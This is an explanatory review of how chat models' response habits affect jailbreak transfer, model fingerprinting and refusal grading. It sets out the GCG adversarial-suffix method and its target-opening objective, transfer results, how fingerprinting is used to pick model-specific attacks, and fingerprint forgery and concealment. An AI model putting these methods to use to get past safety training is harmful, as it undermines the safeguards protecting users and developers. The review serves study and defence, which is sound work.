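# How language models' response habits affect jailbreak transfer and the reach of defences

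## Response habits, jailbreaks and transfer: the basic ideas

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but researchers keep finding ways around that training. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 methods from 2023 to 2025. Some need access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models do not release. An attacker may instead develop a jailbreak on an open model (the source model) and then try it on another model (the target model). Success on the target is called transfer. Some jailbreaks transfer to models from several companies, while others work on almost no model except their source.

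Chat models also differ in style. One tends to begin its answers with "Sure, here is" and a list, while another answers directly in a paragraph, and each has its stock ways of refusing. These habits raise two questions. The first is whether a mismatch of style between source and target blocks transfer, because an attack tuned to one model's usual phrasing pushes another model towards words it rarely uses. The second is whether defences learn style instead of harm, so that they work for the models and phrasings their designers considered but fail on others.

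### How a reply takes shape

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

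Every factor after the first depends on what the model has already written, so the opening (the first few tokens of the reply) affects every later choice. A reply rarely moves from "I can't" to giving instructions, or from "Sure, here is" to an apology.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how fast a model's choice of next token narrows as it writes. Their "branching factor" is the exponential of the average entropy per token, effectively the number of plausible next tokens. It usually fell as a reply went on. When they replaced the text so far with random tokens, it rose sharply and then fell again as the model continued, so much of the narrowing comes from the model's conditioning on its own words. Training a model for chat has a separate effect, strongest at the start of a reply. Chat models had two to five times fewer plausible next tokens than their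 base models, and at the first positions the number could drop from 12 to 1.2, which makes the opening close to a fixed phrase.

Refusals vary less in their first token than compliant answers do. *SDialog* (2025), a paper about a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems, reports measurements of this in Llama-3 8B Instruct (2024). The model's refusals mostly began with "I". Its first tokens in response to harmless requests were more varied, and the most likely one, "Here", had an average probability of only 0.26. The sampling method in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses the same regularity, because a few tokens are typically enough to tell whether a model is refusing.

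### Where manner and refusals come from

A base model has learned to continue text but has no settled way of answering questions or requests. Developers turn it into a chat model by post-training, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Some methods first train a reward model to predict these preferences, then tune the chat model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs.

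Language models learn their manner of responding and their refusals in the same training runs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the data recipe of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The 2.1 million SFT examples include 302,406 ordinary conversations from one dataset and about 61,000 examples from two safety datasets. The 150,000 DPO pairs draw on the same three sources. A model trained this way learns from the same examples both when to refuse and how a refusal usually sounds.

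Preference data can also instil habits that no developer asked for. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used collection. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When answers were rewritten to differ mainly in structure, preference models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred the structured versions too, but they disagreed with the reward models more than half the time about vague or jargon-heavy answers. A chat model trained to score well with such a reward model will drift towards whatever that reward model overvalues. The drift also depends on the reward model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the same Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct model became much wordier when trained with a reward model for English, and slightly terser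 but more prone to use headings when trained with a multilingual one.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of post-training changes only a model's manner of responding. They used Llama 2, a model family from 2023, and adjusted only the last step, which converts the model's internal state into token probabilities, so that the base model's output resembled the chat version's. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers to plain harmful questions 66% of the time. With the adjustment it gave none, the same as the chat model. The adjusted model solved 14% of mathematics problems, compared with 23% for the chat model. The original base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens of a reply. Re-weighting words at the output was therefore enough for these models to pass a test of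 refusal, but the test included no jailbreaks, and such shallow refusal might not hold up against one.

### Decision, wording and representation

Two models can make the same decision about a request but express it in different wording and formats. Suppose someone asks how to keep a loaf of bread fresh. One model writes "Sure, here are some tips for keeping bread fresh:" and adds five bullet points. Another writes "Keep it in a paper bag, and freeze whatever you won't eat within two days." Both have complied, and the advice may well be the same. Refusals vary in the same way. One model might write "I can't help with that" and another "I'm sorry, but I'm not able to assist."

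To state this exactly, let d stand for what a reply does, comply or refuse. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x then splits into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

The factor P(d | x) covers the decision. The factor P(y | x, d) is the probability of a particular reply among all those that carry out the same decision, and it covers both content and form. The response-style prior is the part of this second factor that concerns form. It consists of the probabilities a model gives to different ways of opening, wording and formatting a reply, for a given decision. The split is a way of describing finished replies. It does not imply that the model decides before it writes, and it works poorly for replies that lecture, deflect or help only partly.

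Neither factor describes how the model represents the request internally, in its activations (the numbers it computes while reading the prompt). These activations can encode that a request is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, documented this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The extra training data were innocuous, such as general instructions and school mathematics, yet the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

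Cao and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to each original model and applied it unchanged to that model's fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Slightly later, at the last position before the reply, the versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in those that still refused. A probe detects information in the activations that the model may not use. Even so, the refusal rate alone could not have shown whether a model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests or still distinguished them and answered anyway.

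Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a related conclusion by deleting the direction in OLMo-3's activations that separates refused requests from answered ones. This cut refusals on the test set from 25% to zero and hardly changed the model's moral judgements. The base model had only a faint precursor of the direction, which fits the view that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism. Refusal appeared to draw on broader moral content in Llama-3.1-8B than in OLMo-3.

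### The target-opening objective

The idea of attacking a model through its opening has a well-known origin. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search for an adversarial suffix, a string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker adds to a request. Any such search needs a quantity to minimise. The probability of one complete harmful answer would serve poorly, since a request has many possible answers and each answer fits only one request. Zou and colleagues chose a target opening instead, a compliant phrase that repeats the request. For the question about bread it would be "Sure, here is how to keep bread fresh". If the model can be brought to the point where this is its likeliest beginning, they reasoned, it will probably carry on and deliver. They credited the affirmative start to earlier work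 on manual jailbreaks. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target opening:

L = −log P(target opening | request and suffix)

The search, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), makes small changes to the suffix and keeps those that lower the loss L. Summing the loss over many requests and several source models favours a suffix that works for all of them.

The split into decision and wording shows what this loss measures. A refusal almost never begins with "Sure, here is", so the probability of the target opening is roughly P(comply) × P(target opening | comply), and

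L ≈ −log P(comply) − log P(target opening | comply)

The attacker cares about P(comply). The other term, the probability that a compliant reply uses the target phrase, belongs to the response-style prior and can differ widely between models that are equally likely to comply. Suppose two models each comply with probability 0.9, but one uses the phrase in 40% of its compliant replies and the other in 1%. The probability of the phrase is then 0.36 for the first model and 0.009 for the second. A high loss may therefore come from a phrase the model rarely uses as much as from a low probability of complying.

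### Reading a table of transfer results

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a grader judges the reply harmful. The grader can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, a language model or a person. A transfer table lists success rates by source and target model. The one below gives results from Zou and colleagues, in per cent, for 388 harmful requests not used in the search. Their source models were Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models from 2023.

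| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request with an instruction to open agreeably | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

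Each column compares the attacks with the baseline, which is the request alone, and each row shows how widely one suffix transfers. Adding Guanaco as a source model raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, so the effect of changing the source models depends on the target. The attacks rarely succeeded on Claude 2, which was a clear exception to the word "transferable" in the paper's title. "Universal", also in the title, means that a single suffix works for many different requests. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models might have been more vulnerable because Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT, an early hint that resemblance between models could explain transfer. They also found that transfer rose during the first half of a search and then declined while the loss on the source models kept falling, so a lower source loss did not guarantee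 a better attack on other models.

The figures count success in different ways. The bottom row records a success if any one of several suffixes works, and for PaLM 2 the researchers checked eight replies per request and accepted any hit. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, showed how much such choices can matter. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly harmful requests with no attack, drew 50 replies to each with very random sampling, and counted a success if any reply passed the grader. The ASR was 83%. Some of the requests were harmless, which is another reason to check the success rate without an attack before crediting a jailbreak.

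An attack's success on the source also matters. Xu and colleagues define the transfer ratio as the ASR on the target divided by the ASR on the source. In their tests, a method called LLM-Adaptive, which also steers models towards fixed first words such as "Sure", had an average ASR of 43% on the targets and a ratio of 0.46. DrAttack had an ASR of only 11% but a ratio of 2.62. Ratios above 1 probably arise when the source is harder to attack than the target, so a weak attack can have a high ratio. The models' release dates matter too, but newer models are not always harder to attack. Used directly on each model, LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 95% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 0% with o1-mini, a later OpenAI model, but on 95% with Qwen3-235B, released in 2025.

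Finally, a grader makes mistakes, and they need not fall evenly across targets. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the grader catches and FPR the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models with the same true rate, 0.5, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. One model comes out at 0.46 and the other at 0.60, because the grader errs towards leniency with one and towards severity with the other. They point to a real instance in Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe way of responding that two different graders often mistook for a harmful answer.

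## Recognising a model from its answers

A mismatch of style can explain failed transfer only if chat models differ considerably in style. To measure how much they differ, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each answer. If the models all wrote alike, the classifier could do no better than guess.

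### Telling five chat models apart

The main group was five commercial chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations and instructions. Sun and colleagues gathered 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. Their classifier was LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn text into numerical vectors, with an added layer that picks one of the five models. It used at most the first 512 tokens of each answer.

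The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the validation texts, where chance is 20%. With only two candidates, its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT and DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek. It reached 96.3% on four smaller post-trained open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B), where chance is 25%. Accuracy on their base versions was lower, at 87.3%, but these were continuing web text instead of answering questions, so post-training may not explain the whole gap.

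High accuracy puts a lower bound on how different the models are. Let Pᵢ(y) be the probability that model i produces the text y, averaged over the prompts. If N models supply equal numbers of texts, the best accuracy any classifier can reach is

A = (1/N) × Σ maxᵢ Pᵢ(y)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The sum equals 1 when the models have identical distributions, which gives chance accuracy, and N when no two models ever produce the same text. An accuracy of 97.1% means that the five distributions hardly overlap.

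Small differences between models can be enough to tell them apart. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so a slight preference that recurs over hundreds of tokens can identify a model almost with certainty. Consistent with this, the classifier's accuracy rose as it read more of each answer, levelling off at about 256 tokens.

Differences between models are unusually large at the start of an answer. From the first token alone, the classifier was right about half the time, which puts the sum in the formula at roughly 2.5 or more for the five chat models, on a scale from 1 to 5. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to refer back to the prompt with phrases such as "According to the text". As the previous section described, post-training narrows a model's first tokens almost to a fixed phrase, and evidently that phrase differs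 between models.

Two checks make it unlikely that the result comes from the choice of prompts or decoding method. Classifiers for the open-weight models, trained on answers to one collection of prompts, still scored between 88.3% and 99.1% on answers to three others. When Sun and colleagues sampled from one Llama model with different decoding methods, a classifier could barely tell the methods apart (50.0% to 59.6%, with chance at 50%), so the habits depend much more on the model than on its settings.

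### Where the signal lies

To find out which features of the texts identify the model, Sun and colleagues removed or altered parts of them and classified the resulting versions. The table shows the percentage of texts that the classifier attributed to the correct model.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| First token only | about 50 | about 50 |
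| Markdown only, all words masked | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1 | 93.8 |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 | 92.2 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 | 57.5 |
| Chance | 20 | 25 |

Formatting alone is often enough to identify a model. Given only the markdown structure of each answer (headings, bold type, lists and code blocks), the classifier matched nearly three quarters of the chat models' answers to the correct model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, used bold type and headings much less than the others.

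Models can still be recognised without their usual formatting. Asking the open-weight models for plain text, with no lists or markdown, lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. Much of the remaining signal comes from word choice, regardless of order. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% on the chat models. Common words helped too, since Claude used "the", "and" and "of" less often than its competitors.

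GPT-4o mini paraphrased every answer, and a classifier trained on the paraphrases still identified the source model with 91.4% accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that an answer's meaning helps identify the model, for example through how much detail it includes. But a paraphrase usually keeps the original's order and structure too, so this test does not isolate meaning. Accuracy fell to 58.1% with summaries, which discard most of that structure along with the detail.

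*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) combined the two kinds of disguise. The experiment used eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and a simpler classifier trained on far fewer texts. The classifier matched 81.4% of the raw answers to the right model, where chance is 12.5%. Cutting words from the beginning and end of each answer lowered accuracy to 76.1%, so the opening helps but isn't essential. Stripping formatting, capitals and punctuation as well lowered it to 67.0%. A full paraphrase alone lowered accuracy to 71.9%, and a paraphrase followed by the same stripping lowered it to 55.9%. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more here than in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, but accuracy again stayed well above chance after every change.

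Modarres and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on the task. When they trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, it correctly classified 95.3% of answers that argued a case or gave advice. Accuracy was 35.9% for requests to rewrite a given text and 39.4% for requests to combine given sources. In these last two tasks, the prompt supplies most of the content, so less of the answer depends on the model.

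The response-style prior covers the form of a reply, but a classifier uses whatever distinguishes the texts, including the examples a model picks and the points it leaves out. The 97.1% accuracy is therefore evidence of differences in form and content together, while the markdown and first-token results are fairly clean evidence of differences in form.

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Given answers from four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues' classifier picked the right model 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The 14B and 32B versions were the hardest pair to tell apart, with 63.1% accuracy where chance is 50%. Modarres and colleagues report similar accuracy, between 61% and 72%, for pairs of Llama models. Llama models from different generations were often easier to tell apart than two sizes from one generation, so size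 does not seem to matter most.

### Recognising the models of 2026

A classifier of this kind is trained on a fixed set of models, but developers replace their models every few months. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these updates in *Who's Behind the Text?* by training Sun and colleagues' method on one older version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. It identified the correct family for 99.6% of new texts from the same versions, and for 95.0% when the subject matter and system prompt changed. Accuracy fell to 72.0% on later versions of the same families, and to 65.3% when the subject matter changed too. Part of a family's style therefore persists across versions, but an update changes it more than a new topic does.

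Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, does better. It adapts one language model to each family's texts separately, then checks token by token which adapted model gives an unknown text the highest probability. A cap on each token's contribution prevents a few unusual words from determining the result. ATLAS reached 84.3% on later versions and 74.3% when the subject changed too.

Large models can now identify which model wrote a text without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five current models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked them to name the model that wrote it, without a list of candidates. The texts came from 34 models built by 11 companies. On texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company 99.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5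 97.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol 58.8%. On texts from the other eight companies, none of the five models scored above 35%.

They rarely recognised the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company. It was right 64% of the time on three models that had been public since before mid-2025, presumably because its training data contained many examples of their writing.

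The reasons these models gave describe each company's writing style. According to them, GPT hedges its claims, omits the serial comma and favours aphorisms. Claude puts spaces around its dashes and treats opposing views charitably. Gemini uses many adjectives and mixes straight and curly quotation marks. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers, but the three most accurate models gave largely the same ones.

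### How style spreads through training data

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the example replies, including those that affect only style. If the examples come from another model, the fine-tuned model should therefore pick up that model's habits. Sun and colleagues tested this in both directions.

The researchers first fine-tuned two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had generated. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then fine-tuned a single base model, Qwen2.5 7B, once on answers from the chat version of Llama and once on answers from the chat version of Gemma. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. In these experiments, the source of the training examples shaped a model's style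 far more than the base model did.

Commercial developers mix data from many sources and add preference optimisation, which creates habits of its own, so their models should show weaker resemblances. Sun and colleagues looked for resemblances by training a classifier on all but one of the models, then recording which of those models it matched to the omitted model's answers. The classifier assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of model-written text. These results suggest a resemblance, but the classifier had to choose a model it knew, even if none was closely related to the omitted one.

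Desai and colleagues met the same problem and found a partial way round it. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed about nine in ten texts by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. But their explanations included few of the traits that distinguish Claude, so they had probably just given a familiar name. Kimi K3, however, does seem to write like Claude. Fable 5.2 had recognised Moonshot as the source of 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but it attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude. The three most accurate models all remarked on the same dry wit in K3 as in Claude, and Argon also noticed the spaced dashes. The same happened with GLM-5.3, from Zhipu. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shifts. Anthropic has reported that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs, and the change in style fits that report.

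A student model can resemble its teacher without being a copy. ATLAS identified the right teacher for every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tried, even when students of the same teacher had different base models. Modarres and colleagues could still tell students from their teachers in all three pairs they examined, with accuracies from 74.6% to 99.6%. These findings are compatible because the closest of several candidate teachers may still differ from the student. They don't establish whether a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses along with its style, since attack transfer may depend on internal similarities that the wording does not show.

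### Identifying a model by questioning it

The studies so far use passive fingerprinting, in which an observer works with whatever text a model produces. In active fingerprinting, the observer chooses the questions. The usual target is an application, such as a customer-service chatbot, whose operator does not reveal which model it runs on.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, built the best-known tool of this kind. The main difficulty is that the operator can change how a model answers, by giving it a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see), by adding retrieved documents or by altering the sampling settings. A good query q therefore has to meet two conditions. If v and v′ are two models, s and s′ are two such configurations and d measures the distance between answers, then

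- the average of d(v(q), v′(q)) over pairs of models should be large, and
- the average of d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q))) over pairs of configurations should be small.

A step-by-step search through about 50 candidate queries selected eight that work well together. They include questions about the model's maker and training data, a greeting that mixes three languages, and a plainly harmful request. The harmful request is useful because models refuse in their own characteristic words, whatever the system prompt.

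Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. OpenChat 3.5 and SOLAR, two open models from other developers, both named OpenAI as their maker, most likely because their training data contained ChatGPT's outputs. For fingerprinting, though, a consistent wrong answer is as useful as a correct one.

A small neural network then reads the eight answers and names the model. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on 42 model versions, with system prompts and other settings absent from its training data. It was right 95.3% of the time with all eight queries and about 90% with the first three. Accuracy was lowest, around 85%, for Llama 3 70B, which the network confused mainly with closely related models such as another company's fine-tuned version. A variant that can add new models to a database without retraining correctly identified those added models 81.3% of the time.

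Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, replaced the hand-guided choice of queries with reinforcement learning. A program chose sets of queries from a pool of 50 and was rewarded for the accuracy of the resulting classifier and penalised when the set grew too large. It settled on three queries, which correctly identified the model in 169 of 180 trials (93.9%) across nine small open models. Three queries picked at random from the same pool already succeeded in 148 trials (82.2%). The 93.9% is not directly comparable with LLMmap's 90% for three queries, because this test had far fewer candidate models and varied only the sampling settings.

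*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) showed that a website can often recognise the model behind a browsing agent (a program that uses a language model to operate a web browser) from its clicks, scrolling and pauses, without seeing any replies. Across 14 models, scores for recognising an individual model ranged from 45% to 96%, where chance is about 7%. These agents all ran on the same control software. A classifier trained on them dropped almost to chance when tested on agents running different software, so the fingerprint depends on both the model and its software.

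Defenders can also use the technique to identify the model driving a cyberattack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy services that make an intruding agent write something, such as a short note justifying a change to a system, before it gets what it is looking for. From how the agent wrote and any model name it declared, they identified which of 15 models was at work in 90% to 92% of cases.

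### Hiding a model's identity

An operator who knows which queries to expect can intercept the answers. One defence tested in the LLMmap paper looked for replies that contained a refusal phrase or the name of a model or company, and replaced them with a fixed sentence or the answer of a randomly chosen model. Either replacement cut identification accuracy by more than half. However, other kinds of queries, which the filter did not catch, brought accuracy back to about its old level. Thirty everyday requests drawn at random from a public collection of instructions were enough for 90% accuracy, and an operator could hardly block such requests without closing the service.

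Kurian and colleagues tried a more general method, in which a second language model reworded every answer before the user saw it. LLMmap recognised each of their nine models in at least 90% of trials without this step, and in 5% to 45% with it, depending on the model. The best of seven instructions for the rewriting model brought the average recognition rate down to 24.4%. The reworded answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 would mean identical vectors. But that measure is rather coarse and could easily miss a changed number or a dropped "not".

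This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, who still identified 91.4% of paraphrased answers. The most likely explanation is that they trained their classifier on paraphrases, whereas LLMmap's was trained on unaltered answers. Kurian and colleagues also changed the rewriting model at random, which would make the task harder. Their results show that rewriting defeats a classifier that was not trained on rewritten answers. An attacker who trained one on such answers might well recover much of the lost accuracy.

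Random delays between a browsing agent's actions made the classifier less accurate, but it largely recovered after Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on recordings with delays. Telling a model to lie about its name also does little to hide it. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models this instruction in the honeypot experiments, the declared names became useless, but the models' writing still helped to identify them.

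A provider can also forge a fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weak model to answer fingerprinting queries as a stronger one would. A dishonest provider could then sell the cheap model under the expensive one's name. The forgery works because the queries sample only a small part of a model's behaviour, which fine-tuning can copy without copying the rest.

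### Fingerprints that prove ownership

Model developers also use "fingerprint" to mean a mark deliberately planted in a model to help detect whether a competitor has reused it. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a particular response to a secret query. If a competitor's model gives the same response, the two are probably related. LLMmap instead relies on a model's ordinary habits of response.

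Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, call these approaches proactive and passive, a different distinction from the one between active and passive observers. Their own method, LLMPrint, tests for ownership without changing the model. It uses GCG, the search procedure behind Zou and colleagues' adversarial suffixes, to find harmless prompts for which the model is only slightly more likely to produce one random word than another as its first token. A model derived from the original tends to keep these small differences in likelihood, while an unrelated model would share them only by chance. Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and almost 700 fine-tuned or compressed versions. It identified most of the derived models, with very few false positives.

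The same kind of search can produce strings that affect several unrelated models, as transferable jailbreaks do, or strings that work only within one lineage, depending on what it optimises. Hu and colleagues aimed for lineage-specific strings by keeping the preference small, so their success does not show that optimised strings are model-specific in general.

### From identification to attack

Research on fingerprinting often treats identification as the first step of an attack, as it is in conventional computer security. LLMmap argues that someone who learns that a chatbot runs on an open model can download a copy and develop an attack on it in private, with full access to its internals; if the model is closed, the attacker can practise on the developer's interface instead of the chatbot, whose operator might notice. Lugoloobi and colleagues add that the attacker could look up jailbreaks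 known to work on that model.

This is plausible, and Pasquini and colleagues demonstrated it once, on a copy of a chat application that they ran themselves. They identified the application's model as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, optimised a prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions) for a local copy of that model, and used it successfully against the application. They did not try the attack without identifying the model first, or with an injection made for another model, so the demonstration shows that the two steps can be combined but not how much the first contributes to the second.

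That contribution is easy to define. Let p(m) be the probability that the service runs on model m, and s(a, m) the success rate of attack a on that model. An attacker who does not know the model should choose the attack with the best average, while one who does can choose the best attack for each model. Identification is worth the difference:

V = Σ p(m) maxₐ s(a, m) − maxₐ Σ p(m) s(a, m)

V is zero whenever a single attack is the best choice for every model. The transfer table from Zou and colleagues in the previous section allows a rough estimate of V, assuming that the five commercial models are equally likely and that the attacker has two suffixes, one developed on Vicuna and the other on Vicuna and Guanaco. An attacker who cannot identify the model does better with the second suffix, which has an average ASR of 30.4%. Perfect identification would let the attacker switch to the first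 suffix for GPT-4 alone, raising the average by about one percentage point, to 31.5%. Trying several suffixes on each request, which requires no knowledge of the model, gave an average of 49.9%.

Identifying the model should help an attacker more if they can develop a new attack on it than if they can only choose between two suffixes. In Xu and colleagues' results, LLM-Adaptive was on average about half as successful on other models as on its source, so aiming it at the right model could roughly double its success. The benefit depends on the model, however. The same method never succeeded on o1-mini, so knowing the target would not have helped the attacker there.

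The attacker may also need to know the exact version. The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco worked far more often on Claude 1 than on Claude 2, so an attacker who knew only the company would not have known what to expect. The models tested by Desai and colleagues are very good at naming the company. LLMmap tries to identify the version, but only among those in its database.

Even if identifying a model from its style proved very useful, that would not make style a cause of vulnerability. An operator who prints "powered by GPT-4o" on a web page gives away the same information without any analysis of style. Two models could refuse exactly the same requests and be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, while a classifier told them apart perfectly by their use of commas. In terms of the split introduced earlier, a classifier can succeed using only differences in P(y | x, d), which give no information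 about P(d | x), the chance that a model complies.

A small experiment in LLMmap's appendix shows that similarity of style is a poor guide to similarity of safety. Pasquini and colleagues compared the fingerprint of Llama 3.1 8B with those of five modified versions. The most similar fingerprint belonged to a version whose makers had removed its refusals. The least similar belonged to a version fine-tuned on medical data. That version still refused harmful requests, but in different words, and its answers wrongly named OpenAI as its maker.

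Sun and colleagues' first-token result bears more directly on jailbreaks. Half of the chat models' answers could be attributed from the first token alone, so models differ in how they open their replies. An attack that aims for a fixed opening depends on how likely that opening is in compliant replies. But the study used ordinary prompts, and a model that a jailbreak has pushed into answering a harmful request may not open in its usual way. To show that the difference in openings affects transfer, an experiment would have to change the opening that an attack aims for, or the one that a model prefers, without changing the model's willingness to comply.

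## How models word refusals and what automatic graders miss

The style differences described so far come mostly from ordinary answers. Refusals matter more for jailbreak research because many automatic graders judge whether an attack worked by searching the response for refusal phrases. If models word their refusals differently, such a grader can be accurate for one model and badly wrong for another. Researchers can then mistake its errors for differences in how well an attack transfers.

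### Refusals by model and generation

The first five tokens of a refusal differ between models. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, counted the openings of safe replies to 2,000 harmful prompts and found that Llama 3.1 8B most often began with "I can't", Mistral 7B with "It's important to note that" and Qwen2.5 7B with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". Llama was also the most repetitive. Its ten most common openings, all starting with "I can't", covered 1,119 of the prompts, compared with 701 for Mistral's ten and 576 for Qwen's.

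Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, studied whole refusals. They sent 200 harmful requests to 12 models, running four both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used GPT-5.5 to label whether the model refused, what reason it gave and what else the refusal contained. In a sample of 100 replies, GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on whether the model had refused in 95 cases, and on the reason in 72 of 77 refusals. The table gives the percentage of each model's refusals that had a given feature, for models run without reasoning.

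| Model | No reason given | Apology | Refusal only implied | Calls the request wrong | Supplies a safe alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 94 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 61 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 88 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 82 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 5 | 91 | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 25 | 6 | 78 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
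| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 14 | 31 | 84 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 61 | 22 | 72 | 45 |

The older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, mostly refused with a fixed sentence. Of the 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason, 72% were identical. Llama 3.1 8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request", sometimes with "accommodate" in place of "fulfill". Newer models usually give a reason, most often that the request is harmful or illegal. Their refusals vary more because an explanation has to refer to the request.

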